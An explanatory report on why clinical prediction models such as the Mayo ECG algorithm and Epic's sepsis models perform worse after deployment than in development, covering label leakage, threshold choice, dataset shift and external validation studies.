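# Gaps between tested and field performance in clinical and industrial machine learning, and their lessons for AI agents

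## How predictive models are tested before and after they reach users

Predictive models are computer programs that use available information to estimate something unknown, such as the chance that a patient has a disease or that a machine part will fail. Developers now usually build them by machine learning. They give a program many past cases with the right answers, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its outputs closely match those answers. Most systems in the older hospital and factory studies are fixed-task models, which turn a set kind of input into a set kind of output, such as a risk score or an image grade.

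Predictive models have often scored well in development and then performed worse, or helped less, after adoption. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for predicting the course of Covid-19, and note that clinicians routinely use very few published models. They mainly blame a lack of fair testing on the kind of patients the models are for, along with small samples, incomplete reporting and the lack of any clear link to a clinical decision. Developers now face the same problem with language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out whole tasks instead of returning a single score.

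### From training data to a first score

Software from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, that analyzes electrocardiograms has gone through nearly every stage of testing in public. An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a short, cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity, which the software checks for signs of a weak heart pump. Doctors normally confirm the condition with an echocardiogram, a more expensive ultrasound scan that measures the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves it with each beat. The developers trained a neural network on paired ECGs and scans from 44,959 Mayo patients to identify people with an ejection fraction of 35% or less (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021, *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*).

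The scan result serves as the outcome label, the recorded answer against which researchers score a prediction. Labels can be less reliable than they seem. When Attia and colleagues later tested the software on Russian data, two standard ways of calculating the ejection fraction agreed poorly, and the researchers had to choose one. Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transforming sepsis management* that sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has no single gold-standard definition. Two studies of the same sepsis alert can therefore score it against different answers.

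A model's score on its own training cases is a poor guide to its accuracy when those cases are few. Collins and colleagues show this with data on 20,207 trauma patients. They built models to predict death from four real clinical measurements and ten columns of random noise, using samples of 200 to 10,000 patients. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model built on all the data scored 0.815. Models built on small samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1 on the patients used to build them. These models had fitted chance patterns in their samples, which is called overfitting.

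Developers test a model on cases it has not seen, either by holding some cases back or by repeatedly resampling the data. This is called internal validation because the test cases come from the same source as the training data. It can expose overfitting, but it cannot show how the model will perform elsewhere, because the training and test cases share the same hospital, machines and record-keeping practices. It also cannot reveal a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, if one hospital's scans carry a distinctive mark and most of its patients are sick, a model can score well on held-out scans by detecting the mark.

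### What the scores measure

The Mayo network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each ECG, and the software flags the patient if that number reaches the decision threshold, which the developers set at 0.256. With that threshold, the software flagged 86.3% of true cases (its sensitivity) in the held-out test and left 85.7% of non-cases unflagged (its specificity). Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

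Researchers usually use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) when they want a measure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. The Mayo model's AUROC of 0.93 means that, given a random patient with a weakly pumping heart and a random patient without one, it scores the first patient higher 93% of the time.

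The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it does not measure whether the predicted risks are correct. Suppose that a software fault cut every patient's predicted risk in half. The ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but many sick patients would drop below the threshold and the software would miss them. Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the condition. Collins and colleagues consider a loss of calibration more likely than a large loss of ranking ability when a model is applied to new data.

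Staff who receive alerts care most about the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are true cases. It depends on how common the condition is as well as on the model:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and run it on 1,000 patients in two places.

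| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| True alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| PPV | 47% | 14% |

In the first setting, nearly half the alerts are right. In the second, staff get about six false alerts for every true one, even though sensitivity and specificity are the same. The total number of alerts falls from 170 to 114, so counting alerts alone would not show that a smaller share of them are right. Hospitals use the term "alert burden" for the number of alerts staff must handle, including false ones.

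### Other patients, other hospitals

External validation means testing a model on data from places, people or periods that played no part in its development. The mildest kind stays in the same hospital and moves forward in time. The Mayo developers did this with 8,600 new patients and obtained an AUROC of 0.92, almost unchanged. (Attia and colleagues call this an internal study because the patients were Mayo's own.)

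The software did worse in Russia, where Attia and colleagues ran it, without retraining, on 4,277 adults from a general population survey in two cities. The AUROC fell to 0.82, which is still respectable, but sensitivity at the original threshold fell to 26.9%. The software caught 7 of the 26 people whose hearts pumped weakly, and 111 of the 118 people it flagged did not have the condition. With so few true cases, the sensitivity is uncertain (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 47.8%), but even the top of that range is far below the Mayo figure.

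The main difference was in the people tested. The Mayo patients had been referred by doctors for heart tests, and 7.8% of them had the condition, compared with 0.6% in the Russian survey. Such a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to is called dataset shift. The recording equipment also differed, and the researchers could not say for certain which change had lowered the AUROC. Lowering the threshold to 0.0163 recovered much of the sensitivity, catching 22 of the 26 cases, but the software then flagged 36% of everyone tested, and because the condition was so rare, only 1.4% of those flags were correct.

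A later version did much better in American hospitals. In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested a rebuilt model on records from four health systems outside Mayo, with the label changed to an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Among patients who, like Mayo's, had been sent for a heart scan, the AUROC was 0.92, sensitivity was 84.5% and specificity was 83.6%, close to the original held-out results.

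That result excludes 2,040 of the 16,000 ECGs, which the software could not process, in most cases because of a filter setting on the machine that recorded them. When Carter and colleagues counted every such ECG as a wrong answer, sensitivity dropped to 76.5%. Although the patients came from outside, Mayo coordinated the study, and Anumana, the company behind the device, paid for it. Checks by outsiders are hard to arrange in this field. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, cite a comparison in which researchers wanted to test published ECG models for this condition but could obtain only 4 of 51.

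External results vary widely from one model to another. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alert widely used in American hospitals, scored an AUROC of only about 0.63 in one external validation, according to Papareddy and colleagues. Collins and colleagues argue that having an external validation study is not enough to call a model "validated", because performance will differ between places and periods and no set of tests can prove that a model will always work. A hospital that wants to know how a model performs on its own patients needs local validation, which tests the model on cases from the site that intends to use it.

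### Running the model unseen

All the tests so far can use stored records, which are tidier than live hospital data. In a working hospital, results arrive late and file formats depend on how each machine was set up. In a silent trial, researchers run the system on live cases but hide its output from staff, so it cannot harm patients or alter the decisions it will be scored against.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which ones had a blockage that would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images. In the silent trial it was 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney. The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training set, but adjusting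 for age and for the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.84. After the team retrained the model with the extra cases, it reached 0.92 in a second silent trial.

*DEPLOYR* describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system. Its developers used it to run twelve models that predict laboratory results, without showing the predictions to clinicians. The AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than those measured on stored data. One likely reason is that some items that appeared in the data warehouse as available at the time of prediction were not available in the live system.

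A silent trial can also forecast workload. Teams at Duke, whose staged process appears in *Accelerating health system innovation*, count alerts per shift and measure how long each takes to evaluate, alongside the usual accuracy measures. No silent trial can show how staff will respond once they see the output.

### Live use and trials of outcomes

Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) tested the Mayo software with clinicians in a randomized trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*. They assigned 120 primary care teams either to receive the software's ECG results or to continue usual care, and followed 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure. The results entered the clinics' workflow (the sequence of people, tools and decisions through which they could lead to action) by email. According to *Provider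 Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, a positive result triggered a message suggesting an ultrasound scan, and clinicians who neither ordered one nor gave a reason received a reminder.

Within 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction (here 50% or less) in 2.1% of patients in the teams with the software and 1.6% in the others. That is about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients, and because the teams were randomly assigned, it is good evidence that the software caused the increase. Yet even with reminders, only 49.6% of the flagged patients in the teams with the software had the scan, against 38.1% of comparable patients whose doctors saw no alert. No one could have predicted how many flagged patients would be scanned from a test of the software's accuracy.

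The trial counted diagnoses. Only a trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without the system can show whether earlier diagnosis keeps them out of hospital or helps them live longer. Bollmann and colleagues found no demonstrated benefit on hospitalization or death for ECG models of this type, but neither of the two randomized trials they reviewed was designed to look for one. Outcome trials are expensive but possible. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports that one with 15,965 patients met its primary outcome. It tested a different ECG model, which warned doctors about hospital patients at high risk of dying.

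### Three different gaps

When people say that a model failed in practice, they may mean any of three things. The first is an accuracy gap, where the model is less accurate on new data than it was in development, as happened with the Mayo test in Russia. Retraining or recalibrating the model may close the gap, and sometimes a new threshold is enough.

In a workflow gap, the model is as accurate as before, but its inputs or output do not fit the way people work. The ECG machines whose recordings the software rejected are an example of an input problem. The positive results that led to no scan are at least partly an output problem, though a doctor may have had good reason to decline. More training data would not solve either problem.

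An outcome gap exists when a model is accurate and staff act on it, but the people it was meant to help fare no better. This can happen because the available treatment does little at that stage of the disease, or because doctors would have found the same patients a few days later anyway. Establishing such a gap requires measuring outcomes and finding no improvement. The Mayo software's effect on survival is unknown, so it may or may not have an outcome gap.

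The gaps are easy to confuse because they can look alike. In Toronto, a file format problem was the main cause of the model's AUROC of 0.50, but anyone who saw only that score would have concluded that the model could not interpret kidney images.

### Language-model agents

A language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. A language-model agent is a system in which such a model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools to complete a task. For example, a coding agent given a bug report might search the code, change a few lines, run the program's tests and try again if they fail. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory and runs its actions. Researchers who test an agent are testing the model and the harness together.

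## The Epic Sepsis Model: reported accuracy and accuracy at other hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis from their electronic records. Epic Systems, which makes the record software, released version 1 in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from tests at three sites. Outside researchers have since tested version 1 and mostly got lower figures. At one hospital, the model ranked patients no better than chance in the period when a warning would have been most useful.

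The model was part of software that many hospitals already had. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) cites Epic's chief executive as saying that the company's record system serves 54% of patients in the United States.

### How version 1 turned records into alerts

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of predictive model. It multiplies each item of information about a patient by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1:

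risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x stands for an item in the record, such as the patient's heart rate or an order for an antibiotic. Each b is a number that the computer sets during training. The penalty keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support larger ones, which reduces overfitting. Epic's inputs include demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. According to Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. (An encounter is one visit or one hospital stay.)

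The software shows the risk as a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 to 20 minutes during the patient's stay. Each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert. Epic recommends a threshold between 5 and 8, and the operations committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

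What staff see also depends on the hospital. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes two county hospitals in Houston where a pop-up interrupts any doctor or nurse who opens the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or more. The pop-up appears only when someone opens the chart, so a patient can have a high score for some time before anyone knows.

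### The test at Michigan

Wong and colleagues tested version 1 on 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019 at Michigan Medicine, which had supplied none of the training data. They counted a hospitalization as a sepsis case if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the record had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%, involved sepsis.

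The AUROC was 0.63, and calibration was poor. With the threshold at 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83% and the PPV was 12%. In 1,000 hospitalizations, about 70 patients have sepsis. At these rates, the model flags about 23 of them and misses 47, and also flags about 158 patients without sepsis.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that even staff who respond only to a patient's first alert would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case of sepsis. Papareddy and colleagues give a much higher figure for the same study, about 109 alerts per true case. Both figures can be right only if the higher one includes repeat alerts on the same patient, or if only alerts shortly before sepsis begins were counted as correct.

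An alert is most valuable when clinicians have missed the case. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about five per 1,000 hospitalizations. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in all, so staff would have had to look at 38 flagged patients to find each of these cases. The 183 patients are 7% of everyone with sepsis, including the many whom clinicians had treated promptly. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, misreads this figure as the share of septic patients missed by clinicians that the model identified.

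### Billing codes and the moment of onset

Singh attributes the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's to how Epic labeled sepsis cases. Epic counted a stay as a sepsis case if the hospital had billed for sepsis. Billing practices vary between hospitals, and between departments of the same hospital, so billing codes are an unreliable record of who had sepsis. Epic also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work.

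A model trained on this label learns what patients look like when doctors recognize sepsis. Sepsis that nobody diagnosed has no billing code, so the model gets no useful examples of it. The Michigan definition can include undiagnosed cases because its surveillance criteria are based on what happened to the patient and don't require a billing code. Some of the model's misses may therefore be the kind of case that Epic's label left out.

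Singh says that Epic's analysis is not wrong and that the two sides differ over the definition and timing of onset, though he considers Epic's definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The Michigan label is clearly better for evaluating an alert, because patients whose sepsis goes unrecognized stand to gain most from a warning. But the Michigan test differed from Epic's in the hospital, the label and the timing of onset, so comparing the results cannot show how much each difference contributed to the drop from Epic's range to 0.63.

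### Epic's objections

In a statement that Jercich quotes, Epic also called the researchers' configuration of the model hypothetical and said it ignored the analysis and tuning a hospital should do before going live. Epic said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team, which assesses deteriorating patients throughout a hospital and wants to miss few cases, but attending physicians and nurses would need a higher threshold to reduce false alerts. The company pointed to earlier research in which the model had predicted sepsis accurately, and Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* notes that some providers had reported success with it.

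The test evaluated hypothetical alerts, because Wong and colleagues left out hospitalizations in which staff could have received a real one. This exclusion kept alerts from influencing the treatment and outcomes under study. The threshold was realistic, because it lies within Epic's recommended range and Michigan used it for its real alerts.

A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but the model, which already missed about two thirds of the sepsis cases, would then have missed more, and the AUROC would have stayed the same. Tuning can also mean adjusting a model's weights to local patients, but version 1 had fixed weights, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so hospitals had little to tune apart from the threshold.

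Epic's best point concerns the 183 patients who received antibiotics late. The company said that the model, used in real time, would likely have identified them when others might have missed them. The model's scores did flag them, but only a study of live alerts can show whether busy staff would have picked them out from nearly 7,000 flagged hospitalizations and treated them sooner.

### Orders that reveal a doctor's suspicion

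Version 1 uses antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who suspect sepsis usually order antibiotics. If the order raises the score, the model appears to predict sepsis when the score partly reflects the doctor's judgment. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict. It raises the AUROC on stored records without giving doctors new information.

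Kamran and colleagues measured the effect at Michigan by scoring the model over three stretches of the same hospital stays. They used 77,582 hospitalizations from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They inferred that a clinician suspected sepsis from any order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or a measurement of lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood of severely ill patients.

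| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the sepsis criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 figure has little practical meaning because it includes scores from after patients became septic. The 0.62 figure almost matches the result Wong and colleagues obtained at the same hospital. The model ranked patients slightly worse than chance before there was any sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Of the patients it flagged at that stage, 5% developed sepsis (the PPV), about the same share as among all patients.

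Changing which scores were included moved the AUROC by 0.40, while the model, hospital and definition of sepsis stayed the same. That is at least twice the gap between Epic's reported range and the 0.63. Comparing two published figures for a sepsis model therefore requires knowing when each set of researchers stopped including scores.

Early scores matter because doctors usually acted before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis hospitalizations, they had already placed at least one of the four orders. American quality rules encourage this by rewarding hospitals for treating possible sepsis early. Doctors were often only slightly ahead of the criteria, by a median of 55 minutes for antibiotics, but that was enough to make many of the model's correct alerts redundant.

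The AUROC also fell, to 0.53, when Kamran and colleagues ignored all scores after the first blood culture order. It was 0.61 when they ignored scores after the first order for fluids. Doctors often order a blood culture because they strongly suspect sepsis, but they give fluids for many reasons, so the pattern fits the idea that the model's scores depended on doctors' suspicion of sepsis.

Leakage does not explain the whole drop, because the record also contains less information early in a stay. The median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 by the time the sepsis criteria were met. Among patients with similar numbers of orders, the model still did worse before treatment, though the difference shrank as the number of orders grew.

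The researchers also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for predictions made before treatment, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. A rough reading is that more than half of the Epic model's drop reflects the difficulty of predicting sepsis that early from the available data, and the rest reflects its dependence on what clinicians do. The simple model's poor result also suggests that removing orders from Epic's inputs would not have been enough to give a good early warning. All of these results come from one hospital.

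Live alerts in Houston were also late. Ostermayer and colleagues studied 145,885 emergency department encounters during 2023, and the pop-up appeared in 7,183 of them. Sepsis began within the next six hours in 550 of those, which gives a PPV of 7.6%. Those 550 were about 10% of all 5,433 sepsis cases. The reported sensitivity of 14.7% leaves out septic patients whose alert came outside the six-hour window. Of the flagged patients, 31.4% had sepsis at some point during their stay. In half of those cases the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

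The Houston figures are approximate. The number of alerts in the six hours before sepsis is 550 in one analysis and 1,126 in another. Staff could also see the pop-ups, which may have prompted some of the antibiotics and blood cultures that the researchers used in their definition of sepsis. Even with the higher count, half of the alerts for septic patients came too late to predict sepsis.

*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a separate study in which researchers concluded that the model flagged sepsis long after clinicians had recognized and acted on it. Epic replied that its model was the most accurate of the scoring systems compared and that each organization chooses its own threshold. That ranking would help a hospital choose between warning scores, but if all of them flag sepsis later than doctors do, even the best may add little.

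### Differences between hospitals

The model also performed worse than Epic reported at hospitals outside Michigan. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) evaluated version 1 at nine networked American hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The AUROC varied from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals, and even the highest value was below the bottom of Epic's reported range.

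The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital from the researchers for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of encounters), and 0.72 at the two with the least (4.0% and 4.8%). The hospitals in between follow the pattern less closely, with an AUROC of 0.70 at one with a sepsis rate of 8.2% and 0.60 at one with a rate of 6.5%.

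A likely reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other serious problems when most patients are already very sick. Lyons and colleagues suggest that models like this may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill. But those hospitals tend to have less sepsis, which lowers the PPV and may cancel the benefit of a better AUROC.

Version 1 has done better at some sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran it silently at four health systems that had switched their live alerts to Epic's newer, locally retrained version. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, matching Epic's own results at the best site. The study included every emergency department patient with a score from both models, many of whom went home within hours. Such patients are often easy to rank below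 septic ones, which may explain part of the improvement.

The share of alerts that were correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV) remained low. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, version 1 had a PPV of 7% to 14%, or about six to thirteen false alerts for every true one. More than 100 organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025, according to figures Epic gave the researchers.

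*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations of version 1. The lowest value matches the Michigan figure from before treatment. The range therefore reflects both real differences between hospitals and differences in scoring rules, and a hospital could not use it to predict its own result.

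### Epic's other prediction tools

Epic sells hospitals several other models, and some lost more accuracy than others. Patel and colleagues gathered 22 external validation studies covering more than 2.3 million patients and combined each model's results in a meta-analysis, a statistical method for averaging across studies. They took Epic's own figures from documents that the company shares only with institutions that have access to its systems.

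| Epic model | What it predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model, version 1 | Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration index | Unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Readmission model | Unplanned return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care index | Death, usually within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
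| No-show model | Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The pooled sepsis figure covers 922,754 patients, but the results behind it are not all independent. Nine of the eleven results come from Lyons and colleagues. The other two come from one Michigan hospital over overlapping periods, so the pooled figure counts some hospital stays twice. Results also differed so much between sites that the average is a poor guide to the result at any one site. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to begin with a silent trial.

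The deterioration index shows that a commercial model can keep its accuracy at hospitals that had no part in building it. Seven studies with 542,983 patients gave a pooled AUROC of 0.79, almost exactly Epic's own figure. Individual results ranged from 0.63, in a group of 500 Covid-19 patients, to 0.85. But even with a respectable AUROC, most alerts can be false. In one large study at seven hospitals, a threshold that caught half of the deteriorating patients had a PPV of 6%, and one with a PPV of 14% caught 24% of them.

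Different outcome labels may help explain why this index stayed accurate at other hospitals and the sepsis model did not. A death or a transfer to intensive care is clearly recorded with a time, and hospitals have less room to disagree about whether it happened. An Epic model that predicts death in intensive care was also about as accurate in a single outside study (AUROC 0.89) as Epic had reported (0.90).

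The end-of-life index is a partial exception, because its outcome, death, is just as clear, yet its AUROC still fell from Epic's 0.89 to 0.76. Two of its three outside studies covered only cancer patients, who are more alike than the general population and so harder to rank by risk. The mix of patients probably accounts for part of the fall, but even in the third and broadest study, which followed 215,731 older adults, the AUROC was only 0.82.

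## Version 2 of the Epic model: what local retraining changed

Epic released a rebuilt sepsis model, version 2, in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company began work on it in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan study appeared. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2 for live alerts, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues for their 2026 study. Version 2 ranks patients considerably better than version 1 did, but most of its alerts are still false.

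### Trees, a clinical label and local records

Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110, and assigns a number to each resulting group. Training starts from a rough prediction and adds small trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain:

new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × output of the new tree

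The learning rate is a small number that limits how much each tree can change the prediction. In version 1, each input had a fixed weight regardless of the patient's other readings. In a tree model, a fast heart rate can add more to the predicted risk when blood pressure is also low, and no one has to specify that combination.

Epic also replaced its billing-code label with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction at about the same time. Wong and colleagues treated an infection as suspected when a doctor ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and the patient received at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the order. They counted organ dysfunction when the patient's score on SOFA, a standard scale of organ function, worsened by at least two points between 48 hours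 before and 24 hours after the suspected infection.

This label reflects a patient's physical state better than a billing code does, but it still depends on what doctors do. If nobody treats a patient's sepsis, the record shows no antibiotics and the patient counts as a non-case. The label is a legitimate target for prediction, as *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues, but its meaning and timing depend on when doctors decide to investigate.

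The third change was local training. Epic now recommends that each hospital train the model on its own records before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues describe how this was done at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. Epic set the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The hospital group matched each input to the corresponding item in its records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from January to May 2023.

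A hospital that trains the model on last year's patients and tests it on this year's is doing only the least demanding kind of external validation. It can use a good result to predict how its own copy will perform, but the result is much less informative for a hospital that has yet to train one.

### Results at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested locally trained copies of the model on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. At each site they set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases so they could compare the other measures fairly.

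| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, correct alerts | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

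Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Michigan's result was just below that range, and Emory's and MetroHealth's were above it. Version 1, running silently on the same encounters, did worse at every site and threshold.

Even so, in 1,000 encounters at Michigan, the model flags about 25 of the 41 patients with sepsis and about 160 without it. The model's AUROC is highest at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct there than at OHSU, where sepsis is more than three times as common.

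Version 2 depends less than version 1 on doctors having already acted. When Wong and colleagues excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. In a similar test of version 1 at Michigan, the AUROC had dropped below chance. The results at Mass General Brigham are less consistent. Excluding scores from after the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics left the AUROC unchanged under Sepsis-3, but excluding scores from after the first lactate order cut it from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision rose at the same time, so the lactate filter may also have changed the mix of patients in the test.

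Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins outside the hospital than sepsis that develops during a stay. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 72% of cases at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% at OHSU.

The mix of patients without sepsis probably affects the AUROC too. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, which probably raised the overall figure. That figure is relevant to an alert that covers everyone, since staff don't know at first who will be admitted, but it is a poor guide to how well the model ranks patients who are all sick enough to stay.

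### Sepsis cases without an early blood count

The four-site results leave out many sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless complete blood count results are available, because scores without them vary too much. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count, since they had no usable score beforehand. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% at OHSU, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

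The 60% sensitivity applies only to septic patients with a usable score. Counting the excluded patients as missed would lower it to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. An alert might have added little for many of the excluded patients, because the criteria include cultures and antibiotics, which suggests that doctors already suspected an infection. But a hospital would still get warnings for fewer than 60% of all its septic patients. Retraining cannot fix this, because the number of patients without a usable score depends partly on how quickly staff draw blood and the laboratory reports the result.

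### Why one threshold cannot serve every hospital

The model's score is not a probability, so a score of 30 does not mean a 30% risk. Local training also gives each site a different model, so the same score can mean different things at two sites. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would miss more septic patients if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory would get more false alerts if it used Michigan's.

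Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues on hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. That threshold would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites. Each hospital would have to test the model on its own patients to find out which result applied to it.

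Even one hospital group may need several thresholds. Dutta and colleagues found that a score of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity across all encounters. That threshold caught 82% of sepsis cases with a PPV of 11% and flagged about one encounter in five. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best balance was at 18, which caught 69% of cases with a PPV of 20% and flagged more than a third of those patients. No threshold gave a PPV above 50%, even high ones that few patients reached.

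### The same scores under three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham between March and August 2024. They scored the same predictions against three commonly used definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to the US government | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
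| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research and building models | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

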